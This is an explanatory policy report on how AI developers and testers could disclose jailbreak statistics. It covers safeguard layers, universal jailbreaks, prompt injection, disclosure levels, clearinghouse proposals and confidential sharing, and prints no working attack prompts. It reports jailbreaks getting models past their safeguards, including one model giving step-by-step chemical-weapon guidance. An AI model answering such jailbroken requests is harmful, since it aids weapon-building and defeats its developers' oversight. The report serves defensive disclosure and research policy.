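# Publishing AI jailbreak statistics: what companies can disclose without helping attackers

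## What a jailbreak statistic is and what can be disclosed

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had jailbroken every model it had tried.

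Developers and outside testers therefore hold a good deal of data on these failures, including how many jailbreaks they have found, how often attempts succeed, and how long a skilled attacker needs. A jailbreak statistic is any figure of this kind. Some appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Much of the data stays private, as Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models for AI developers, complained when it began to publish its own. Whether companies can publish more without making misuse easier depends heavily on which figures they publish and how much detail they include.

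### How a deployed model is protected

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists four kinds of safeguard, and most of the debate's vocabulary comes from them. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. An attacker has got past this safeguard when the model answers anyway.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller, that check what users send and what the model writes back, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Persuading the model to answer is different from getting past a classifier, so a prompt can overcome the model's own refusal and still be blocked. This difference was central to the dispute reported in VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

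In monitoring, the developer searches past use for patterns of misuse, and attackers evade it by going unnoticed. Access limits determine who can use a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026: Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. An outsider who got hold of a partner's account would have bypassed the access limit without a jailbreak.

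Developers build a safety margin into their classifiers. Anthropic's, for example, block many requests that are probably innocent, and some jailbreaks get only as far as that margin, producing answers that the company would have had little objection to giving. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* traces a recurring dispute to whether such cases count as jailbreaks. Developers tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass of all the filters, while security researchers often use it for any method that produces restricted output. Two people could therefore honestly report different totals for the same month of findings, one counting zero jailbreaks and the other a dozen.

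A rate also describes a whole system, including whichever safety layers were on during the test. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found that the rate of harmful responses to its adversarial prompts ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive. It also found that the protections companies add to their consumer products can make a real difference. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's outer layers. Davies notes that attackers who can change the weights directly can remove the guardrails altogether.

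### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and two things that are neither

A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has it can keep asking. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Testers care about it much more than about a single embarrassing reply because building a weapon takes many questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one of them leaves most of the work undone.

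Sources differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". Anthropic requires it to unblock an entire class of harmful behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the word to added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, require it to work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. A technique that unblocked harmful requests across all of cybersecurity, but in no other domain, would clearly qualify under Anthropic's definition and less clearly under the other two.

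In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them while working for an innocent user. Gray Swan measures the two separately and in different units. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, its prompt-injection figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks, and they range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Its figures for jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons give the chance of success within one attempt, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

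Some people also call it a jailbreak when a user gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation starts. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes the prompts itself. A jailbreak count that included these cases would mostly measure users' curiosity about system prompts.

### Seven levels of detail

A company can disclose the same flaw at seven levels of detail: its existence, the number of such flaws, an overall failure rate, the failure rate by model and type of harm, the general class of technique, the method, and the working prompt with its output. In an invented example, an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak for Tarn 2, the flagship model of a developer called Tarn. The jailbreak gets the model to answer most questions about making chemical weapons.

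A company can disclose **that a jailbreak exists**, as when Tarn announces that a tester has got past Tarn 2's safeguards on chemical weapons. Customers learn not to rely on those safeguards alone, and officials learn that there is a problem to ask about. Attackers learn that the safeguards can be bypassed, which anyone who knew Davies's record would have assumed.

Tarn adds a **count**, saying that it has confirmed three universal jailbreaks this year. Defenders can compare that with last year's count if Tarn has kept the same definition and searched as hard. An attacker learns that several jailbreaks exist, but not how to find them. But counts depend heavily on the search. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that tests safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within the scope of its testing.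 Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, described a universal jailbreak that had got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

**An overall rate.** Tarn reports that attackers succeeded in 2% of test attempts across all its models and all types of harm. A rate is more informative than a count of successes because it accounts for the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 157,308 successful breaks in one attack competition in November 2026, but participants made 5.7 million attempts, so the success rate was 2.8%. The public can use Tarn's overall rate to follow a trend. Attackers get a rough idea of how persistent they need to be, but they don't learn which model or subject to try.

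Pooling results can hide differences between models, though. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on eleven types of harm, first with plain harmful requests and then with jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This difference of 7.57 percentage points is the average resilience gap, the fall in the rate of safe responses under attack. But three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without them.

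A company can publish **a rate by model and type of harm**. Tarn reports that on chemical weapons, its flagship, Tarn 2, fails in 9% of attempts and its smaller model fails in 1%. A business can use these figures to choose between the models, and a regulator can ask why the flagship is worse. An attacker can also use them to pick the weaker model for each type of harm.

Publishers already disagree about whether to disclose per-model figures for a single type of harm. Gray Swan publishes them with the models named, but keeps its test items private. For example, it reports 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, against 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Maple and colleagues withhold all such figures for now because they cannot yet attach proper margins of error, and they plan to publish most of them once they can. For weapons of mass harm,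 they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all models.

**The general class of technique.** Tarn says that the jailbreak belongs to a family that researchers have already named and described. Other developers then know what to test for. An attacker can also narrow their search, but could have done much the same by reading the literature. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the broad approaches that worked, because earlier papers had already documented them, but leaves out the exact wording.

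A publisher can also disclose this level without the one before. When the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots in 2026, it listed the classes of technique it had used but labelled the products A to D. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* points out that readers therefore cannot tell which company's model produced which attack plan. This gives attackers some idea of which techniques to use but not which product to use them on, and it doesn't help buyers choose a product.

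**The method.** Tarn explains how the tester built the prompt, without printing it. Engineers at other companies can now reproduce the flaw, look for variants in their own models and design a fix that covers more than one wording. An attacker with some skill can also reproduce it. Publishing the method would also raise the jailbreak's score on two draft severity scales, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's scale gives full marks for "discoverability" to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. The other scale is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that its top mark for ease of discovery goes to techniques anyone can look up and use.

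**The working prompt and its output.** Tarn publishes both in full. Outsiders can check the claim exactly, and any developer can train a classifier on the example. But attackers can copy the prompt and use it until Tarn blocks it, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can block it in copies already downloaded. The output is also a hazard, because people can still use instructions for a weapon after the prompt is blocked. Publication also spoils the prompt as a test. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train against published prompts and raise their scores without making their models any more robust. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more disclosure than companies now allow, would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs.

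### Who can receive the information

Publication is the widest form of disclosure, but Tarn's tester can also choose narrower ones. The developer needs the most detail because it has to reproduce the flaw to fix it. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to tell the affected developer about serious security flaws first and then the public, generally within 60 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure and is long established in software security.

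Other developers have an interest as well, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Transluce reserves the right to warn them, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share such information with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers often cannot do the same, because those who report through a bug bounty sign confidentiality agreements that leave it unclear whether they may warn a second company. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

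Governments have begun asking to be among those told about jailbreaks, especially since June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since committed to notifying US officials of significant jailbreaks. CNAS proposes going further by having two federal bodies receive reports, reproduce the attacks and authorise what the public is told.

Controlled access lets vetted researchers examine evidence that should not be published openly. Maple and colleagues, for example, reserve their prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. The last audience is the public, which includes customers, journalists, legislators and would-be attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would pass each report to the companies and agencies concerned and release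 totals to the public.

### Three figures that go by one name

People use "the jailbreak rate" to mean at least three things. One is success in tests, usually measured as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced harmful output. The Gray Swan percentages are of this kind. They depend on who attacked, what methods they used, and how strict the judge was.

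Another statistic is the effort needed to find a working jailbreak, in hours or money. Davies described two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours to break the newer one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. It estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 on either of the two strongest models, if a universal jailbreak for them existed at all. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to its success rate, since one that took weeks to find may work nearly every time.

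The last is frequency in real use, or how often actual users get harmful help in this way. Laboratory tests can't measure this. Only the developer, or whoever runs the model, has the logs needed to estimate it, and the estimate will leave out any cases the monitoring missed. If somebody posted Tarn's prompt on a popular forum, frequency in real use could rise sharply overnight while the rate in Tarn's last round of tests stayed at 2%. The "jailbreak frequency" that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish seems to be a different measure, a count of the flaws that people report.

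There are three broad camps on disclosure. One would publish statistics for each model by default. Another would share them confidentially among developers and governments. A third, which includes Maple and colleagues, would publish the results and how they were measured, but withhold the attack prompts and the procedures and code for producing them.

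## The case for publishing failure statistics

Supporters of publishing figures for every model argue that customers can't tell whose safeguards are better. A bank choosing between two models can compare their prices and standard test scores, but developers describe safeguards in different terms, and sometimes only with adjectives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of its November models, calls Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards strong, but a competitor could use the same word for much weaker ones. Regulators have the same difficulty deciding which models need closer scrutiny, and other developers can't copy the most effective safeguards without knowing which those are. Outside testers such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI now publish some comparisons, but they don't have the developers' records of what has failed.

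Developers also judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that they often use criteria outsiders can't see, so one company may treat a flaw as an emergency while another treats it as minor. They argue that companies tend to understate severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and in Gleave's experience the developers listen to its findings but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for a fix. Gleave has an interest in making this argument because FAR.AI does outside testing, but the incentive he describes exists regardless of his interest.

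A developer can publish plenty of numbers without disclosing how it judges them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for those models, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) asks Anthropic to make clear what result would have moved the model into its higher category of biological risk. He agrees with the company's decision, but readers cannot check the threshold for themselves.

The case also assumes that good safeguards depend largely on effort, so that developers would spend more on them if customers could see the results. Some of FAR.AI's research supports this. By combining simple, public techniques, FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. Leading companies had evidently reached very different levels of protection, although the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from spending. Google is less hopeful,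 and has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Most of the evidence that outside pressure changes what companies do concerns Anthropic. After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, the company opened a channel for anyone to report cyber jailbreaks and let them publish their findings later. Its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons stayed much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that pressure explains the difference better than the size of the danger does. But this is one company, and a government taking a product off the market puts much more pressure on a company than a poor figure in a public table would.

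Finally, supporters of publication think that secrecy does little to hinder serious attackers, because they can test the models themselves. A bank, by contrast, is unlikely to hire a red team for every model it considers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both groups appear to have started without published success rates. But these examples show only that some attackers manage without the statistics, and weaker attackers might still find them useful.

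### A public record for each model

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a clearinghouse that would publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long they take to fix. It would grade every report by the same criteria and ask outside specialists to check the dangerous outputs.

Suppose the clearinghouse confirms twelve jailbreaks in Tarn 2 over a year, three of them in its highest severity class, and Tarn takes nine days on average to fix them. For a model from a rival called Quill, it confirms two jailbreaks, one of them in the highest class, and Quill takes 70 days on average. A customer could see that Quill takes much longer to fix jailbreaks, which Quill would be unlikely to advertise. The customer would learn less from the number of jailbreaks, because more researchers may have examined Tarn 2.

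Time to fix is therefore the more reliable figure, because it depends less on how many people were looking for jailbreaks. A company can improve it only by working faster or by persuading the clearinghouse to accept a weak fix.

Parts of the plan don't need a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its severity criteria now, in enough detail that an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity could apply them. Where a company grades reports itself, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the published totals would include the decision. A company that habitually downgraded reports would build up a public record of doing so, without anyone having to publish the jailbreaks.

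### Results with and without safeguards

A failure rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure could do. If a model is weak at chemistry, an attacker who jailbreaks it gets little help with a chemical weapon. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) argues that companies should therefore report two sets of tests, one on a version of the model without safeguards and one on the version they release.

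Developers call the version of a model without safeguards "pre-mitigation" or "helpful-only", and ideally it answers every request it can. Testers use it to estimate what attackers would gain if they got past every safeguard or stole the model's weights. Testing the released version, which developers call "post-mitigation", shows how often it refuses. Either test can understate the danger, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and can't try every jailbreak.

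Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough that the models almost always answered them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and used an automated judge to assess the replies. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the team's shorter account, sorts the results using illustrative limits of 60% correct answers for capability and 20% for compliance.

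| | Complies with under 20% of dangerous requests | Complies with 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 60% correct** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55% correct) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%), each complying with 10–15%. Wider release may be safe. | None of the four. Such a model may be safe today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. |
| **60% correct or more** | o1 (70–75% correct, complying with 10–15%). Controlled release may be safe if OpenAI protects the weights. | GPT-4o (70–75% correct, complying with 50%). OpenAI should strengthen the safeguards before any release. |

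OpenAI's o1 looks about as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on compliance alone and about as dangerous as GPT-4o on knowledge alone. Readers need both results to see that the three models call for different precautions.

The sorting depends heavily on the limits chosen. If the acceptable score on the chemistry questions rises to 80%, all four models move into the top row, and GPT-4o counts as a warning about OpenAI's next model instead of a present danger. The team says its limits are arbitrary and the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation. The sample is also small, since 10–15% of 39 requests is four to six. The team sent the requests without jailbreaks, so the compliance figures measure ordinary refusal. Bowen and colleagues ask companies for a separate test of how well safeguards withstand attack, and a jailbreak statistic would come from that test.

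A developer might argue that one good result is enough, since a model can't do much harm if it lacks dangerous knowledge and won't share what it knows if it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the tests should also help people plan. Weak refusal in a harmless model warns developers that its successor could be dangerous, and a capability test shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards fail. They concede that building a version without safeguards creates its own security risk, but they think companies can manage it by restricting access.

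Their proposal would require less public disclosure than its title suggests. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public whether a model had crossed set danger thresholds. Where full results were too sensitive to publish, companies would share them confidentially with government institutes, which would write public summaries.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

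These grades rest on six indicators. The institute looks at whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how openly it explains its methods for drawing them out, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. It also looks for independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and a bug bounty. None of these is a failure rate, so a customer can learn something from a C+ about how a company tests, but not how often its safeguards fail.

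The three leaders earned their grades by documenting their testing, including tests of helpful-only versions, and by using outside testing partners and bug bounties. They lost marks because none had run human trials on the flagship models in question, and because almost no company gets a truly independent review. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint." The panel also doubted that testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind were independent. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the testing at xAI, which did not answer the institute's survey.

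The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. It therefore has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that simply discloses little. This is good evidence for the campaigners' point about comparison, since a bank's purchasing department is unlikely to do better than a panel of specialists with a prepared file on every company. Even the facts behind a grade can be hard to establish. The institute credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies whose programmes explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Both could be right if Meta pays for other kinds of catastrophic flaw, but the grade doesn't show whether it does.

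### What developers already report

Many of the figures that developers publish about their safeguards don't measure failure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Customers can use this figure to estimate how often the safeguards will interrupt their work, sometimes by mistake. But if the safeguards triggered in 40 sessions out of 1,000, nobody could tell from that number whether an attacker had succeeded in any of the other 960.

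Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, but the number of blocks can't confirm it, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

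Two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, come closer to reporting failures. Both state that the company has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This does not rule out any number of less severe jailbreaks, and its value depends on how hard people looked. Anthropic evidently collects further evidence, because one of its risk reports has a section on how available the most effective universal jailbreaks are and how they get fixed.

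The Opus 5.5 card also reports that when Anthropic tested the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools), it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the result reflects only the model's own refusals.

The table lists Anthropic's 2026 statements alongside 2024 documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta that Bowen and colleagues reviewed. Those three companies have released many models since, so the lower rows show how widely reporting has varied, not how the companies compare today.

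| Company and model | What the company reported | Kind of figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Trigger rate | How many harmful requests got through |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Statement about severity | The number of less severe jailbreaks |
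| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Change in blocks | Whether the classifiers missed more attacks |
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | Results on weapons-related tasks with and without safeguards | Capability before and after safeguards | A common test that would allow comparison with other companies |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 (2024) | More frequent refusals than earlier models | Direction of change | The refusal rate, and capability without safeguards |
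| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | No meaningful uplift for malicious actors | Conclusion without a figure | Whether the tested version had safeguards |

Cards written closer together in time can be just as hard to compare. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI used a different measure of jailbreak resistance. VentureBeat considered both measures valid but incomplete. A customer who compared the two headline numbers directly could easily pick the wrong model.

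### Objections to publication

Publishing failures could hurt the companies that look hardest for them. Tarn's twelve jailbreaks might reflect a well-run reporting programme, while Quill's two might reflect an inbox that nobody reads. Bowen and colleagues found a real example in DeepSeek, whose document for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation and therefore no failures. If customers preferred Quill because of its lower count, Tarn's managers would have a reason to cut their testing budget.

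Supporters can answer that an outsider should run the same tests on every model, as FAR.AI did with its four, so that a company can't improve its standing by testing less. This is a good answer for test results, but the clearinghouse's count of reports would still depend on who chose to look. Publishing the number of people who took part would help a little, but it would be safer to give severity and time to fix more prominence than the count.

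Lawyers may worry more about the records themselves. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and a dated report of a jailbreak can prove that the company knew of a danger before someone was hurt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." On this argument, a duty to publish known flaws could lead companies to avoid learning about them.

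Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear of liability, which they suspect already gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, as evidence that liability worries developers. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew its support.

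This doesn't show that xAI ignored the email for legal reasons, since an overworked safety team would look the same from outside. But if fear of lawsuits does discourage companies from keeping records, voluntary publication will miss the worst cases. If an outside body logged each report on arrival, there would be a record whether or not the company replied, and ignoring a report would then be riskier in court than answering it. A company that fixed flaws quickly could also use the log as evidence of reasonable care. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a serious objection to asking companies to publish their own failures, but it applies much less to an outside log.

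Companies can also choose the measures that suit them. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often they refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues note that the models in those tests still refused some requests. Either label could make a model seem less capable of harm than it is, because readers can mistake a refusal in a capability test for a lack of knowledge. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies sell a product as safer than its rivals although they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Publishing more figures would give companies more to select from for such marketing.

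Bowen and colleagues propose addressing this with standard definitions, starting with a rule that a pre-mitigation model must comply with every request it can fulfil. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose shared severity criteria and an outside grader. Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is a start, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Until companies agree on definitions, customers should be wary of choosing between developers based on self-reported figures.

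## The case for limiting what is published

Six of the largest AI developers share information about jailbreaks with one another in confidence, so that they can be frank with competitors without inviting penalties or lawsuits. MLCommons, the consortium of companies and researchers behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, publishes its results so that models can be compared publicly, but keeps its attack prompts private to avoid handing out working attacks or spoiling its own test.

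### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the main result, a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. They are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

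The agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks. It also covers threats, such as information about people trying to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If Tarn and Quill were members, Tarn could send Quill the full prompt that got past Tarn 2's safeguards, and Quill's engineers could check whether it worked on their own model. Members can therefore share details that almost nobody thinks companies should publish.

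The forum first tried the idea on public material. When Anthropic published several jailbreak findings and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. The agreement extended this to unpublished findings and took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. Competition law was one concern, since competitors who exchange information can be accused of collusion.

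The agreement also restricts how members may use the information. The forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, such as testing a company's own models or creating training data to close a known gap. Quill couldn't mention Tarn's jailbreak in a sales pitch, for example. Public reporting isn't on the list either, although "safety research" might cover some of it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to invite other leading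 AI companies to join, set up more channels that could include governments, and distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

The update has no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how many they fixed. The forum's account may well be accurate, but the forum belongs to the members whose success it describes. The forum could publish the number of jailbreaks exchanged and the share fixed without naming a model or describing a technique.

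### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026, the forum explained why it wants to keep this channel separate from legal duties to report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
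| **When** | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| **Who tells whom** | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells an authority, usually because it has to | The company's own teams work with whoever can help |
| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Government awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
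| **Tarn's jailbreak** | Tarn warns Quill about the technique | Tarn notifies a regulator if someone has used it to cause serious harm | Tarn blocks the prompt and searches its logs for misuse |

The forum argues that people share information only if they trust that it won't be used against them. If warning Quill obliged Tarn to file a report with a regulator, Tarn's lawyers would probably advise it to warn Quill less often. The forum therefore wants companies to share near misses and minor flaws through voluntary channels, with mandatory reporting only for clearly defined incidents. Overly broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making their reports hard to compare.

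It also warns that deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause lead to rushed and unreliable reports. An agency that receives reports may not have the staff to act on them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, states that the forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

The argument about trust is plausible, and it resembles the problem of companies not keeping records because they fear lawsuits. It also suits the forum's members, who would have to file the reports. But none of the three activities helps a customer compare Tarn 2 with Quill's model.

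The group also has only six members, and xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are not among them. Attackers can choose whichever model is weakest, so even if the six companies shared everything they know, attackers would still have easy alternatives. The group also excludes outside researchers, who Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. The forum's plan to include more developers would help with the small membership but not with the exclusion of researchers.

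### Keeping the rates themselves secret

The forum's case for confidentiality mostly concerns the flaws, and does not depend on success rates being useful to attackers. People seem to keep rates secret more often than they argue for doing so. For example, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for an earlier version of the benchmark, lists 39 systems as "De-Identified System 1" through 39. Readers could see that jailbreaks had lowered most systems' grades, but not whose systems did worst.

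In its answers to common questions, MLCommons listed this anonymity as a limitation of the benchmark, along with testing only in English, and did not present it as a security measure. It said it planned to identify the systems in version 1.0. It also said its judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions, which would be a good reason not to embarrass a company by name. The Government Accountability Office also left its chatbots unnamed.

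A defender of the practice could argue that attackers can use a named rate to decide which model to try first. They could also extend the forum's argument about trust and say that Tarn may share fewer results with Quill if it expects them to appear in a public ranking. The trust argument holds even if attackers learn nothing from the rate, but it is much weaker for tests that outsiders run.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

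Version 1.0 names its eight systems. MLCommons gave their developers 14 days' notice, and under its policy they could have prevented publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none did. Maple and colleagues then set out which evidence anyone can see and which they keep for authorised reviewers:

| | Published | For authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| **Each system's results** | An overall grade and resilience gap, with the system named | Results by type of harm and by class of technique |
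| **Results across all eight systems** | Average failure rates for each type of harm and each class of technique | The individual responses, human ratings and scores behind the averages |
| **The attacks** | The broad classes, and how MLCommons chose and tested the attacks | The specific attacks, which requests they were applied to, the finished prompts and the code |
| **The judge** | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The AI models it uses, their instructions and the thresholds for a verdict |

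The published results show that jailbreaks sharply increased the rate of harmful answers about weapons across the eight systems, and which systems did badly overall, but readers can't combine these findings to work out which system is worst on weapons.

Maple and colleagues don't want readers to rely on developers' own word. For controlled access, they suggest confidential appendices, secure archives and timestamped submissions, which would also let researchers prove that they found something first. The member organisation's review of the attacks was a useful check, but an outside auditor would be more independent. This matters because people from companies that make AI models help to run the benchmark. One of Maple's co-authors, for instance, works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight models. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers have to take that largely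 on trust.

The need to keep its prompts secret also affected which models MLCommons could test. MLCommons left out closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, partly because testing them would give the developer a copy of the prompts. With open-weight models, it could control what happened to the prompts. Some companies' terms of service may also forbid adversarial testing. As a result, the benchmark doesn't yet cover many of the products customers are most likely to choose between.

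### Why MLCommons draws the line there

Maple and colleagues treat every decision to publish as permanent, since nobody can recall a result once others have copied it. A publisher who is unsure how dangerous a figure is can withhold it now and still release it next year. But waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a hospital buys the weaker of two models this year because nobody published the comparison, publishing it next year won't undo the harm the model does in the meantime.

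They also judge each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from publishing it, rather than the typical harm. Most readers of a table of failure rates on chemical weapons would be journalists, researchers or purchasing staff, so MLCommons would probably publish the table if it considered only typical harm. Under a worst-case rule, it also has to consider the rare reader who wants to make a weapon.

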